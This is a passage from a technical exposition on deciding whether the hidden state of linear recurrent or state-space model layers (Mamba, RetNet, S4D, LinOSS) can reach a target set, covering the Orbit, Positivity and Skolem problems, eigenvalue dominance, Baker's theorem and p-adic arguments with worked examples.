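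The factor kⁿ is also positive, so it doesn't change the sign of c·Aⁿh, and stability therefore doesn't make the Positivity Problem any easier either. With a constant input, the same argument applies to h(n) − h*, and so to every hyperplane or half-space whose boundary passes through h*. *Deciding subspace reachability problems with application to Skolem's Problem* (2024) restates the Orbit Problem in projective space, where scaling has no effect because a state and its non-zero multiples count as the same point.

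A threshold fitted to data will almost never pass exactly through h*. The hard case can still arise by design, for example when a layer receives no input and its probe has threshold zero.

### When all the eigenvalues are positive real numbers

For Mamba and Mamba-2 under a constant input, a bounded run decides the question even if the boundary passes through the limit. After subtracting the threshold, the weighted sum has the form

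u(n) = a₁λ₁ⁿ + a₂λ₂ⁿ + … + a_dλ_dⁿ,

where the λ's are distinct positive numbers and the a's are non-zero. The constant part, if there is one, belongs to λ = 1.

Such a sum has at most d − 1 zeros, even if n can be any real number. A single exponential has none. Dividing a sum of d exponentials by one of them keeps the zeros where they are and turns that term into a constant. The derivative then has d − 1 exponentials and, by induction, at most d − 2 zeros. A smooth function's derivative has a zero between any two zeros of the function, so the original sum has at most d − 1. The weighted sum for the 80-head Mamba-2 layer has order at most 81, so it can cross a threshold at most 80 times under a repeated token.

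Now let λ₁ be the largest of the λ's and λ₂ the second largest. The terms after the first add up to at most (|a₂| + … + |a_d|)λ₂ⁿ in absolute value. The first term exceeds this once

n > log((|a₂| + … + |a_d|)/|a₁|) / log(λ₁/λ₂).

From then on, u(n) has the same sign as a₁, so it can't be zero. Running the model up to that step is enough to decide whether the state ever reaches the hyperplane and whether it ever reaches the half-space.

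For example, a layer might have two entries that start at 1 and are multiplied by 0.9 and 0.8 at each step, with a probe that subtracts the second from the first. The score 0.9ⁿ − 0.8ⁿ starts at zero, rises to 0.2693 at step 6 and then falls back towards zero. With a threshold of 0.25, the state is in the unsafe region only from step 5 to step 9. With a threshold of 0.27, the formula gives 19.0, and checking steps 0 to 19 proves that the state never enters the unsafe region. *Multiple Reachability in Linear Dynamical Systems* (2024) proves that the state can cross the boundary of any half-plane at most twice when a 2×2 matrix has two distinct positive eigenvalues.

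Negative real eigenvalues can be handled by splitting the run into two sequences, one of even-numbered steps and one of odd-numbered steps. The roots of both sequences are the squares of the eigenvalues, so they are positive. The method therefore also covers gated DeltaNet when a single token repeats and the eigenvalues are real, but not when a repeated phrase makes them complex.

### Which layers have a single largest root

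The bound on n also holds when the smaller roots are complex, as long as one real root is larger in absolute value than all the others. *Positive Moments Forever* (De les Coves, Graf and colleagues, 2024) proves that the Positivity Problem is decidable in this case for sequences of any order, and also when all the roots are real.

Two eigenvalues that are not a conjugate pair have the same absolute value only by coincidence. For a real eigenvalue λ₁ to tie with a conjugate pair λ₂ and λ₃, λ₁² must equal λ₂λ₃. The matrices that satisfy such an equation form a set with zero volume in the space of all matrices, just as a curve has zero area in the plane. A generic trained matrix therefore has either one dominant real eigenvalue or one dominant conjugate pair. In the linear recurrent unit, for example, the eigenvalues start at random points of a ring and each has its own learned decay.

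The term from a dominant pair of complex eigenvalues keeps changing sign, so the orbit must enter any half-space whose boundary passes through the limit. It is harder to rule out that the orbit lands exactly on the hyperplane, because the term can come arbitrarily close to zero relative to its amplitude, but the question is still decidable by a theorem on sequences with few dominant roots.

Some designs force many eigenvalues to have the same absolute value:

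| Design | Absolute values of the eigenvalues | Ties beyond conjugate pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear recurrent unit | A separate learned decay for each | None in general |
| S4D-Lin and S4D-Inv before training | All equal to e^(−Δ/2) | All those with the same step size Δ |
| RetNet | One fixed decay γ per head | All those in a head |
| Mamba-3 under constant input | One decay per head | All those in a head |
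| LinOSS-IM | A separate value for each oscillator | None in general |
| LinOSS-IMEX | 1 | All |
| Orthogonal matrix | 1 | All |

Sun and colleagues first gave each coordinate in RetNet its own decay, then simplified this to one decay per head, which made the formula easy to compute in parallel. Lahoti and colleagues also use one decay per head in Mamba-3, so a head with 128 entries can have 128 eigenvalues of equal size. Equal sizes matter only if the target touches the limit; otherwise, the distance bound from the start of this section applies.

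The ties in S4D come from its starting values. *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models* (Solozabal, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025) lists the two common choices, S4D-Lin and S4D-Inv. Both give every eigenvalue of the rate matrix a real part of −½, though training can then separate these real parts. The paper's alternative, S4D-DFouT, starts with one shared decay and N angles spaced evenly around the circle. Despite the ties, the hyperplane question is easy for S4D-DFouT's starting values. Every rotation returns to its starting point after N steps, so u(n+N) is a fixed positive multiple of u(n), and the first N steps show whether u(n) is ever zero.

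A checker cannot rely on convergence for LinOSS-IMEX. *Oscillatory State-Space Models* (Rusch and Rus, 2024) builds the LinOSS layers from simulated oscillators, with friction in the IM version and without it in the IMEX version. There is a practical reason to use the IMEX version, which predicted a frictionless oscillator more than eight times as accurately as the IM version by the end of the test. The IMEX version's eigenvalues have absolute value 1 only while Δ² times each oscillator's weight is at most 4. Above that, one eigenvalue lies outside the unit circle and the state can grow without limit. Training keeps the weights non-negative but doesn't enforce this upper limit, so a checker should test it. *Learning to Dissipate Energy in Oscillatory State-Space Models* (2025) adds a learned amount of damping to each oscillator, which generally changes the eigenvalues' absolute values.

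Orthogonal matrices preserve the length of every state, so they don't give a bounded run either. But De les Coves and colleagues prove by a different method that the Positivity Problem is decidable for orthogonal matrices with rational entries.

### How the gap determines the run

The number of steps depends mainly on the ratio between the two largest absolute values of the eigenvalues. The table assumes that there is a single dominant real eigenvalue and that the coefficients of the smaller terms total 1,000 times the coefficient of the dominant term.

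| Second-largest value divided by largest | Steps before the largest term wins |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 688 |
| 0.999 | 6,905 |
| 0.999999 | about 6.9 million |
| 0.99999999 | about 691 million |

The coefficients affect the run's length much less than the gap does. Raising their ratio from 1,000 to a million only doubles the run, while a gap one tenth the size makes it about ten times longer.

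Ratios like the one in the last row can come from rounding. If the code stores each rotation block of a shared-decay design in 32-bit format, the absolute values of the blocks' eigenvalues differ by a few parts in 100 million, so an exact tie in the design becomes a very small gap in the stored matrix.

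## Points and small subspaces as targets

Distance bounds can't prove that a stable layer without input misses a subspace, because the layer's state decays toward the origin, which every subspace contains. Other algorithms decide every case when the target is a single exact state or a subspace of small dimension. They use exact equations in the powers of the eigenvalues.

### One exact state

Kannan and Lipton's method decides whether Aⁿh = y for some n. It begins by computing h, Ah, A²h and so on until one of these vectors is a combination of the earlier ones. The earlier ones then span a space that the orbit never leaves. If y lies outside that space, the answer is no. Otherwise y is a combination of the same vectors, say

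y = c₀h + c₁Ah + … + c_mAᵐh = p(A)h,

where p is the polynomial c₀ + c₁x + … + c_mxᵐ. The orbit reaches y at step n exactly when

αⁿ = p(α)

for every eigenvalue α of A on this space. A repeated eigenvalue adds equations for the derivatives, starting with nαⁿ⁻¹ = p′(α). The question is now about numbers instead of vectors: given α and β = p(α), which n satisfies αⁿ = β?

A zero eigenvalue affects only the first d steps, which one can check directly. For a repeated non-zero eigenvalue α, dividing the second equation by the first gives n = αp′(α)/p(α). If |α| ≠ 1, comparing absolute values gives n = log|β|/log|α|. Each of these formulas leaves a single candidate for n.

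If α has absolute value 1, comparing absolute values can't determine n, so the method compares heights instead. The height of an algebraic number measures roughly how many digits it takes to write the number exactly. *The Orbit Problem for Parametric Linear Dynamical Systems* (Baier, Jantsch and colleagues, 2021) lists the two rules needed. The height of αⁿ is n times the height of α, and a non-zero number has height 0 only if it is a root of unity (some positive power of it equals 1). So for any other non-zero α, αⁿ can equal β only when n is the height of β divided by the height of α.

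Take the rotating example without its shrinking factor, so that A = [[0.6, −0.8], [0.8, 0.6]] and h = (1, 0). The state at step n consists of the real and imaginary parts of αⁿ, where α = (3 + 4i)/5. For n ≥ 1, the two parts of (3 + 4i)ⁿ leave remainders 3 and 4 on division by 5, so the fraction never simplifies and its denominator is exactly 5ⁿ. The denominator of the target therefore determines n:

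| Target | As a complex number | Only candidate | State at that step | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.8432, −0.5376) | (−527 − 336i)/625 | 4 | (−0.8432, −0.5376) | Reached at step 4 |
| (0.28, 0.96) | (7 + 24i)/25 | 2 | (−0.28, 0.96) | Never reached |
| (0, 1) | i | 0 | (1, 0) | Never reached |

The orbit comes arbitrarily close to all three targets because the angle is not a rational fraction of a full turn. Simulation would show closer and closer misses, but it would not settle whether the orbit reaches either of the last two targets.

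Denominators do not grow if α is an algebraic integer, a root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients and leading coefficient 1. In that case one can switch to a conjugate of α, which is another root of the same polynomial. For example, x⁴ − x³ − x² − x + 1 has two roots of absolute value 1 and another root near 1.722. If αⁿ = β holds for one of the first two, the corresponding equation holds for the third, where comparing sizes gives n. Kronecker proved that every non-zero algebraic integer that is not a root of unity has a conjugate of absolute value above 1. Using a later estimate of how far above 1 it must be, Chonev and colleagues obtain

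n < 60d² ln(6d) · ln|β′|,

where β′ is the matching conjugate of β and d is the degree of α, which is at most the dimension of the matrix. The factor in front of ln|β′| is about 70,000 for d = 16, 1.5 million for d = 64 and 6.5 million for d = 128. A computer can try that many steps.

### When the eigenvalues are roots of unity

If α is a root of unity, its powers repeat, so the equation αⁿ = β either has no solution or fixes the remainder when n is divided by the period. For example, if one eigenvalue requires remainder 1 when n is divided by 3, and another requires remainder 2 when n is divided by 4, then n must be 10, 22, 34 and so on. The Chinese remainder theorem combines any number of such conditions without checking each n in turn.

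The hidden state can take a very long time to first reach a target. For example, suppose a matrix shuffles 100 entries in nine cycles, whose lengths are the primes from 2 to 23. If the starting state has a single 1 in each cycle and 0s elsewhere, it first returns after 223,092,870 steps. If the target is the state just before that return, simulation needs 223,092,869 steps to reach it, but we can find that step number almost at once from its remainders when divided by the cycle lengths.

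### Exact states in a real layer

Many point targets are easy to decide because stored weights have denominators that are powers of two. For example, a state entry that starts at 1 and is multiplied at each step by 115/128, the bfloat16 version of 0.9, equals 115ⁿ/2⁷ⁿ at step n. Since 115ⁿ is odd and a 32-bit number holds only 24 significant binary digits, the exact value fits the format only at steps 0 to 3. From step 4 on, the exact orbit therefore cannot equal any target state that the format can hold. A running layer rounds at every step, so this conclusion does not apply to it.

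A constant input does not make the problem harder. With the extra coordinate that always equals 1, the target y becomes the point (y, 1) in d + 1 dimensions, and the same method applies.

Baier and colleagues also allow the matrix to contain unknown parameters. If there is one parameter and the entries are ratios of polynomials in it, their algorithm decides whether any real value lets the orbit reach the target. S4's trapezoidal rule produces a matrix of this form, with the step size Δ as the parameter, so the algorithm could rule out reaching an exact state for every Δ at once. With four or more parameters, the problem is at least as hard as the Skolem Problem.

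### A line through the origin

If the target is a line through the origin in the direction w, the state may reach any multiple of w. Writing w = p(A)h, each eigenvalue must satisfy αⁿ = a·p(α) with the same unknown number a. Dividing the equation for one eigenvalue by the equation for another removes a:

(α₁/α₂)ⁿ = p(α₁)/p(α₂).

This has the same form as before, with a ratio of eigenvalues in place of a single eigenvalue. If some ratio is not a root of unity, n has a bound polynomial in the input length, and one can try every step up to it. If all the ratios are roots of unity, remainder conditions decide the question, and a repeated eigenvalue again leaves one candidate. In *The Orbit Problem in Higher Dimensions*, Chonev, Ouaknine and Worrell (2013) used this argument to prove that the problem for line targets can be decided in polynomial time in every dimension.

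The earlier remainder argument for the rotating example and the line where the first entry is zero is a special case. The shrinking factor cancels in the ratio of the two eigenvalues, which is (−7 + 24i)/25, and the right-hand side is −1. The nth power of the ratio has denominator 25ⁿ, so it can't equal −1 when n ≥ 1, and when n = 0 it equals 1. The state therefore never reaches the line.

### Two and three dimensions

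A two-dimensional target has two unknown weights:

αⁿ = a₁p₁(α) + a₂p₂(α).

Three eigenvalues give three such equations, and eliminating a₁ and a₂ leaves

c₁α₁ⁿ + c₂α₂ⁿ + c₃α₃ⁿ = 0.

The left side is a linear recurrence sequence of order 3. A 128-dimensional matrix can give up to 128 equations, but the elimination uses only three, so the order does not depend on the dimension of the space. A three-dimensional target leads to order 4 in the same way.

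Ratios of distinct eigenvalues that are roots of unity need separate treatment, because the orbit can then hit the target infinitely often. In a 4×4 example from Chonev and colleagues, the orbit starts at (28, −14, −10, 5) and the target is the plane where 4s₁ + 7s₃ = 0 and 4s₂ + 7s₄ = 0. The orbit enters the plane at step 2, at (133, −21, −76, 12), and returns every third step. The paper gives only every sixth step, but multiplying out shows that step 5 is also a hit. The general remedy is to split the orbit into L interleaved orbits, each advancing L steps at a time. If L is a common multiple of the orders of these roots of unity, no ratio of distinct eigenvalues of A^L is a root of unity.

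For the remaining order-3 equations, the method depends on the sizes of the roots. If one root is larger than the others, its term eventually outweighs theirs, as in the previous section. If all three have the same size, dividing the equation by one term gives two points that move on two different circles in the complex plane. The circles meet in at most two places, and each point reaches any given place at most once. If exactly two roots share the largest size, the proof uses Baker's theorem.

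### How Baker's theorem bounds the step

When two largest terms nearly cancel, a small third term might cancel the rest exactly. Baker's theorem limits how nearly they can cancel. It concerns sums

Λ = b₁ log α₁ + … + b_m log α_m,

where the b's are whole numbers and the α's are algebraic numbers other than 0 and 1. In the version by Baker and Wüstholz, if Λ is not zero, then

log|Λ| > −(16mD)^(2(m+2)) · log H₁ ⋯ log H_m · log B.

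Here Hⱼ is at least the largest coefficient of the whole-number polynomial that defines αⱼ, B is at least the largest |bⱼ|, all these bounds are at least e, and D is the degree of the number field that contains the α's. The exact constants matter less than the dependence on B, because n enters the problem as one of the b's. For algebraic numbers α and β with αβⁿ ≠ 1, Chonev and colleagues derive

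|1 − αβⁿ| > ½ n^(−C), with C = (48D)¹⁰(log H)²,

where H is at least 4 and bounds the coefficients for both numbers. The gap can therefore shrink only as fast as a fixed power of n, while the third term shrinks exponentially. Beyond some computable step, the third term is too small to close the gap.

To see the numbers, extend the rotating example by a third entry that starts at 1 and halves at every step. Let the target be the plane where the first and third entries add up to zero. A hit at step n means

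0.9ⁿ cos(n × 53.13°) + 0.5ⁿ = 0.

Dividing by one of the two rotating terms turns this into

λⁿ + 1 = (a term of size 2 × 0.556ⁿ), with λ = (−7 + 24i)/25.

Here D = 2 and H = 25, so C is about 6.9 × 10²⁰. The theorem rules out any hit after about step 6 × 10²². Checking the earlier steps at a million per second would take about two billion years.

Divisibility settles the same example immediately. Multiplying the equation by 50ⁿ gives

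9ⁿ · Re((3 + 4i)ⁿ) + 25ⁿ = 0.

At step 0 the sum is 2. From step 1 on, 5 divides the second term but not the first, so the sum can't be zero and the orbit never reaches the plane.

This argument uses a different measure of size, the p-adic absolute value, under which a number is small if a high power of the prime p divides it. Van der Poorten proved a counterpart of Baker's theorem for this measure. The proofs for two- and three-dimensional targets use both theorems.

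### What NP^RP means

For targets of dimension two and three, Chonev and colleagues place the problem in the class NP^RP. This class contains the problems that a computer could solve in polynomial time if it could guess a solution and check it with fast randomised tests. Here the guess is the step number n, whose bound is exponential in the length of the input, so the number of digits in n is at most polynomial in that length. Repeated squaring then gives a short list of arithmetic operations for computing Aⁿh, even though the entries may be too long to write out, and a randomised test checks whether the result lies in the target.

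A real computer can't guess, so a problem in this class may not have a fast algorithm. For two-dimensional targets, the 2013 paper attributes the lack of a polynomial-time result to one factor, the prime p in van der Poorten's bound, which can be exponentially large.

Huge bounds are less of an obstacle when the order is small. Bacik, Ouaknine and Worrell (2026), in *On the complexity of the Skolem Problem at low orders*, give a randomised algorithm that determines whether a sequence of whole numbers has a zero among steps 0 to N. For each fixed order, its running time is polynomial in the number of digits of N and of the other inputs, and the bound 6 × 10²² has only 76 binary digits.

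### Why dimension four is different

A four-dimensional target has four unknown weights, so the elimination needs five eigenvalues and gives a sequence of order 5. The arguments from Baker's and van der Poorten's theorems work when at most three roots share the largest ordinary size, or at most two share the largest p-adic size. A sequence of order 5 can fail both conditions.

A four-dimensional target in a five-dimensional space is a hyperplane, so an algorithm for all four-dimensional targets would decide the Skolem Problem at order 5, which remains open. Chonev and colleagues note that an earlier published proof of decidability at order 5 appears to have a serious gap.

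Bacik and Varonka (2026), in *On the Subspace Orbit Problem and the Simultaneous Skolem Problem*, showed that five-dimensional orbits are the only unresolved case for four-dimensional targets. If the orbit has dimension six or more, an algorithm can decide whether it reaches the target.

### More equations make the problem easier

A subspace of dimension t in a d-dimensional space is the set of states that satisfy k = d − t independent linear equations. Each equation gives a linear recurrence sequence, and the orbit hits the subspace when all k sequences are zero at the same step. Deciding whether this ever happens is the Simultaneous Skolem Problem, and Bacik and Varonka prove that it is equivalent to the Subspace Orbit Problem.

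Any weighted combination of the k sequences is also zero at every hit. One can therefore choose a combination that cancels inconvenient terms, find all its zeros, and check whether the original sequences are all zero at those steps.

The case of six eigenvalues and two sequences, which corresponds to a four-dimensional target, shows how this works. If at most four eigenvalues share the largest ordinary size, combining the two sequences can cancel one of their terms and leave at most three. If five or six share it, Bacik and Varonka prove that under some other measure of size, such as a p-adic one, at most three of the six are largest. Cancelling one of these leaves at most two. The known theorems cover both outcomes. If the cancellation happens to remove all the largest terms together, at most three terms remain, and the problem is decidable for sequences that short.

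The general proof repeats this elimination. In each round that does not finish the problem, at least a third of the orbit's dimensions remain, while the target loses at least two. This leads to the main theorem: the problem is decidable whenever

t ≤ 2 log₃ d.

The theorem allows any algebraic numbers as entries, including complex ones. It assumes that no ratio of distinct eigenvalues is a root of unity, and that the orbit still spans all d dimensions after any number of initial steps are removed. Every orbit can be reduced to this form by checking the first d steps, splitting the rest into interleaved orbits, and restricting each to the space it spans. These spaces all have the same dimension, called the inherent dimension, which is the d in the theorem after this reduction.

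The inherent dimension can be much smaller than the state's dimension. Without input, a Mamba-2 head multiplies every entry of its state by the same number, so its orbit stays on a line and the inherent dimension is 1. The starting values of S4D-DFouT also give an inherent dimension of 1, because the orbit splits into N interleaved orbits that each stay on a line.

For targets of dimension four to six, Bacik and Varonka have separate proofs that go beyond the general formula:

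| Dimension of the subspace | Decidable for inherent dimension | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Any | None |
| 4 | 6 and above | 5 |
| 5 | 9 and above | 6 to 8 |
| 6 | 12 and above | 7 to 11 |
| 7 | 47 and above | 8 to 46 |
| 8 | 81 and above | 9 to 80 |

*Completing the picture for the Skolem Problem on order-4 linear recurrence sequences* (Bacik, 2025) extended the order-4 algorithm from real to complex algebraic sequences, so the first row holds for algebraic entries.

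### A fixed share of the dimensions is as hard as Skolem

Bacik and Varonka prove that an algorithm able to decide every target that takes up at most 1 per cent of the orbit's dimensions would yield an algorithm for the Skolem Problem, and that the same holds for any other fixed fraction between 0 and 1. Conversely, an algorithm for the Skolem Problem would make these targets decidable, because it would find all the zeros of any one combination of the k sequences, and one could then test the others at those steps.

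The proof turns one hard sequence into many sequences with the same zeros. Suppose u(n) is a polynomial in two independent exponentials, μ₁ⁿ and μ₂ⁿ, with degree at most 2 in each. Multiplying u(n) by each product μ₁^(in)μ₂^(jn), with i and j from 0 to 99, gives 10,000 sequences with exactly the same zeros as u, because the multipliers are never zero. Together these sequences involve at most 102² = 10,404 exponential terms. Finding their common zeros is therefore a problem with an orbit of dimension at most 10,404 and a target of dimension at most 404, which is about 4 per cent of 10,404. Larger ranges for i and j make this percentage arbitrarily small.

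The construction needs orbits of ever larger dimension, so it doesn't show that any particular target in a 128-dimensional layer is hard. Neither theorem applies when t grows faster than logarithmically but slower than linearly in d, for example like the square root of d.

### State sizes of 16, 64 and 128

The next table assumes that the inherent dimension equals the state size. The fourth column gives the highest dimension that the cancellation method could handle. Above that limit, Bacik and Varonka's counterexamples include instances in which the known theorems cover no combination.

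| State size d | Largest subspace covered | Independent equations needed | Upper limit of the method | dᵗ for the largest subspace covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6 | 10 | 7 | 1.7 × 10⁷ |
| 64 | 7 | 57 | 23 | 4.4 × 10¹² |
| 128 | 8 | 120 | 44 | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ |

For a state of size 128, the unsafe event must therefore consist of at least 120 independent exact equalities that hold at the same step. A readout that is zero in 120 independent channels at once would qualify. A single zero output defines a subspace of dimension 127, which is far outside the covered range.

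The last column indicates how much computation the worst case takes. Bacik and Varonka prove that any hit in these cases occurs before step 2^P, where P is a polynomial in dᵗ and the length of the input. If P were only dᵗ, the bound would have 17 million binary digits for d = 16 and 72 quadrillion for d = 128. For a fixed state size, a randomised algorithm solves the problem in polynomial time, but the polynomial can be enormous.

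Many individual layers take much less computation to check, because the person running the check can choose which terms to cancel. If the eigenvalues are distinct, then for any choice of t + 1 eigenvalues, some combination of the k sequences involves only those. For a line, two eigenvalues are enough. Suppose a layer has eigenvalues 0.99, 0.98 and 0.5, and the ratio on the right-hand side of the line equation is at most 1,000 in absolute value. With 0.99 and 0.98, any hit must occur in the first 680 steps. Choosing 0.99 and 0.5 instead reduces that range to the first 10 steps.

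This shortcut works only if the eigenvalues have different sizes. In a RetNet head, or a Mamba-3 head under constant input without the extra coordinate, they all have the same size, so the check has to use divisibility or the much larger bounds from Baker's theorem.

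## Hyperplanes as targets: the Skolem Problem

The methods for small subspaces combine several sequences that must all be zero at the same step. A hyperplane gives only one sequence, u(n) = c·Aⁿh, and deciding whether it has a zero term is the Skolem Problem. Mathematicians know a good deal about where the zeros can lie and can compute all of them for many sequences.

### How the zeros are arranged

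By the Skolem–Mahler–Lech theorem, the indices at which any linear recurrence sequence of real or complex numbers is zero form a finite set and a finite number of infinite arithmetic progressions.

The sequence 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, … follows the rule u(n+2) = −u(n) and is zero at every odd step. Its characteristic roots are i and −i, and their ratio is −1, a root of unity. A sequence is non-degenerate if no two distinct characteristic roots have a ratio that is a root of unity. In the simpler form of the theorem for non-degenerate sequences, either every term is zero or only finitely many are.

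Every degenerate sequence splits into L interleaved non-degenerate ones, as the orbits in the previous section did. Bacik and colleagues cite a theorem of Schinzel showing that L is less than exp(C·d log d) for some constant C, where d is the order of the original sequence. If the first d terms of one of the interleaved sequences are all zero, so are the rest. The open question is therefore only about non-degenerate sequences with at least one non-zero term.

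### Skolem's proof

Skolem let the step number n be a p-adic integer. An ordinary whole number has finitely many non-zero digits in base p, while a p-adic integer may have infinitely many, extending to the left. Two p-adic integers are close if they agree in many of their last digits.

Suppose A and the vectors c and h have whole-number entries, and choose an odd prime p that does not divide the determinant of A. There are only finitely many d × d matrices of remainders modulo p, so the powers of A eventually repeat modulo p, and some power has the form

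A^L = I + pB,

where B also has whole-number entries. Now take every Lth term, starting from step r. The binomial theorem gives

u(Ln + r) = c·Aʳ(I + pB)ⁿh = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (c·AʳBᵏh),

where the sum runs over k = 0, 1, 2, … and C(n, k) = n(n−1)⋯(n−k+1)/k!. Since pᵏ divides the kth term, the terms become p-adically small, and the sum still has a value when n is any p-adic integer. It is in fact a convergent power series in n.

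By Strassmann's theorem, such a series is either zero everywhere or has only finitely many p-adic zeros. In the first case, the steps r, L + r, 2L + r and so on are all zeros and form a complete progression. In the second, only finitely many of them are zeros. Since r takes only L values, the zeros consist of finitely many complete progressions and a finite set of other steps, which is what we had to prove.

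The sequence u(n) = 6ⁿ − 16 shows the method at work. With p = 5 we can take L = 1, because 6 = 1 + 5, and the expansion is

6ⁿ − 16 = −15 + 5n + 25·C(n, 2) + 125·C(n, 3) + …

Strassmann's theorem also bounds the number of zeros of the power series by the exponent of the last term whose coefficient has the largest p-adic absolute value. Here the constant term and the coefficient of n are divisible by 5 but not by 25, and all later coefficients are divisible by 25, so the series has at most one 5-adic zero.

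The sequence 6ⁿ − 16 does have a 5-adic zero, and we can compute its digits. The number 6ⁿ − 16 is divisible by 25 exactly when n ≡ 3 (mod 5), by 125 when n ≡ 13 (mod 25), by 625 when n ≡ 88 (mod 125), and by 3,125 when n ≡ 588 (mod 625). The remainders 3, 13, 88 and 588 approach the 5-adic zero.

### Why the proof doesn't locate the last zero

The same calculation for 6ⁿ − 36 begins with −35 + 5n, so this sequence also has exactly one 5-adic zero. That zero is n = 2. Strassmann's theorem gives the same count for both sequences, although only this one has a zero at an actual step.

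The sequence 6ⁿ − 16 is never zero for a whole number n, because 16 lies between the consecutive powers 6 and 36. When a sequence has several large terms that can cancel, comparing sizes may not show whether it reaches zero. We can then only compute more and more digits of the p-adic zero. If the digits are all zero from some position on, the p-adic zero is a whole number and the orbit hits the hyperplane at that step. Computing more digits can rule out larger and larger step numbers, but no known method determines in general whether the non-zero digits ever stop.

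There are also bounds on the number of zeros that depend only on the order. According to Bacik and colleagues, a non-zero, non-degenerate sequence of order d has at most

(8dᵈ)^(8d^(6d))

zeros. For order 3 this exceeds 10 to the power of a billion, while the largest number anyone has found is six, in Berstel's sequence. Even a sharp bound would not solve the problem. Someone who had found five zeros and knew that there could be at most six still wouldn't know how far to search for the sixth.

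*On the complexity of the Skolem Problem at low orders* explains that an algorithm deciding only whether a sequence has a zero would be enough to find all of its zeros. If the answer is yes, we can compute terms until the first zero, discard everything up to and including it, and ask again about the rest. The theorem guarantees that the answer will eventually be no.

### Sequences with few dominant roots

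For order 2, c₁λ₁ⁿ + c₂λ₂ⁿ is zero when (λ₁/λ₂)ⁿ = −c₂/c₁, the same equation that determines whether an orbit reaches a line. For higher-order sequences, we need a way to show that a few terms eventually outweigh the rest.

"Dominant" so far has meant largest in ordinary absolute value. Bilu (2025), in *Skolem Problem for Linear Recurrence Sequences with 4 Dominant Roots*, defines dominance separately for each absolute value, including the p-adic ones. A root can therefore be dominant under one measure of size and not under another. Mignotte, Shorey and Tijdeman, and independently Vereshchagin, proved in the mid-1980s that one can compute all the zeros of a non-degenerate sequence if it meets at least one of these conditions:

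- at most three roots are dominant for some ordinary absolute value;
- at most two roots are dominant for some p-adic absolute value.

The proof uses Baker's theorem and its p-adic counterpart to show that the dominant terms cannot cancel too closely. The result has no limit on the order, so it covers a generic trained matrix for a state of any size, because such a matrix has at most two dominant eigenvalues.

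The second condition can help with stored weights when the first fails. Stored weights are fractions whose denominators are powers of two, and a fraction is large in the 2-adic sense if its denominator contains many factors of two. In bfloat16, a rotation with cosine 0.6 and sine 0.8 has the entries 77/128 and 205/256, while one with cosine 0.995 and sine 0.1 has the entries 255/256 and 205/2048. The eigenvalues of the second block are eight times as large 2-adically as those of the first. If a layer consists of these two blocks and the score depends on both, only the second block's pair of eigenvalues is 2-adically dominant, so the theorem applies without comparing ordinary sizes. The bound on n may still be far too large for a step-by-step search.

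### Order 4

A sequence with at most three distinct roots meets the first condition automatically. Four roots can all have the same ordinary absolute value, so the proof needs a suitable p-adic one. Mathematicians showed how to find one in the 1980s for sequences of real algebraic numbers, and Bacik completed the case of complex algebraic numbers in 2025.

Multiplying each term of a complex sequence by its algebraic conjugates gives a rational sequence with the same zeros. The new sequence usually has a higher order, and the order-4 theorem then no longer applies.

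Bacik starts by supposing that four roots fail both conditions. All four then have the same ordinary absolute value, so each root times its complex conjugate gives the same number. Under every p-adic absolute value, at least three of the roots share the largest size.

Each p-adic absolute value has a partner that gives each number the size the original gives its complex conjugate. If the fourth root were smaller than the others under one absolute value, the equal products would make it larger than the others, and so the only dominant root, under the partner. This contradicts the assumption. All four roots therefore have the same size under every absolute value, and the ratio of any two has height zero. By Kronecker's theorem, that ratio is a root of unity, so the sequence is degenerate.

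The "4 dominant roots" in Bilu's title refers to this result, which requires at most four distinct roots in total, so it doesn't cover a sequence with four dominant roots and a smaller fifth one. *Conjectural Decidability of the Skolem Problem* (2026) accordingly gives the limit as three dominant roots, and states that nobody knows how to decide the problem at order 5.

### The remaining case at order 5

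For rational sequences of order 5, the Skolem Problem is open only when the roots are two complex-conjugate pairs of equal absolute value and one real root of smaller absolute value. If a root repeats, there are at most four distinct roots, and Bacik's result applies. If all five roots have the same absolute value, a similar search finds a p-adic absolute value that works.

The numbers −4 ± 7i, 8 ± i and 1 have the unsolved pattern. To find their p-adic absolute values, we factor them into Gaussian integers, which are numbers a + bi where a and b are integers. For example, −4 + 7i = (1 + 2i)(2 + 3i) and 8 + i = (1 + 2i)(2 − 3i). The prime 5 factors as (1 + 2i)(1 − 2i), so there are two 5-adic absolute values, one for each factor. Similarly, there are two 13-adic absolute values because 13 = (2 + 3i)(2 − 3i).

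| Absolute value | −4 + 7i | −4 − 7i | 8 + i | 8 − i | 1 | Dominant roots | Most the theorem allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.06 | 8.06 | 8.06 | 8.06 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 5-adic, from 1 + 2i | 1/5 | 1 | 1/5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 5-adic, from 1 − 2i | 1 | 1/5 | 1 | 1/5 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 13-adic, from 2 + 3i | 1/13 | 1 | 1 | 1/13 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 13-adic, from 2 − 3i | 1 | 1/13 | 1/13 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
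| From any other prime | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |

Every row has one dominant root too many, or more.

To see what goes wrong with four, give the first pair the coefficient 2 and the second pair the coefficient 4:

V(n) = 2(−4 + 7i)ⁿ + 2(−4 − 7i)ⁿ + 4(8 + i)ⁿ + 4(8 − i)ⁿ.

If θ₁ and θ₂ are the angles of −4 + 7i and 8 + i, then V(n) equals 4·65^(n/2) times

cos(nθ₁) + 2 cos(nθ₂).

A lower bound on V(n) requires a lower bound on this sum, which depends on how close the pair of angles (nθ₁, nθ₂) can come to the curve cos α + 2 cos β = 0. Baker's theorem gives lower bounds on the distance to straight lines, because it concerns whole-number combinations of fixed angles, but nobody has a comparable bound for this curve.

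If both coefficients are 2, the sum is cos(nθ₁) + cos(nθ₂), which equals

2 cos(n(θ₁ + θ₂)/2) · cos(n(θ₁ − θ₂)/2).

This product is zero only on straight lines, so Baker's theorem applies to each factor. This gives a computable bound on the zeros, even though four dominant roots remain.

Individual sequences with the unsolved root pattern can also be easy to decide. For example, the order-5 sequence V(n) + 1 has exactly the roots in the table. V(n) is 4 times the real part of (−4 + 7i)ⁿ plus 8 times the real part of (8 + i)ⁿ, so it is always a multiple of 4. V(n) + 1 therefore leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 and is never zero.

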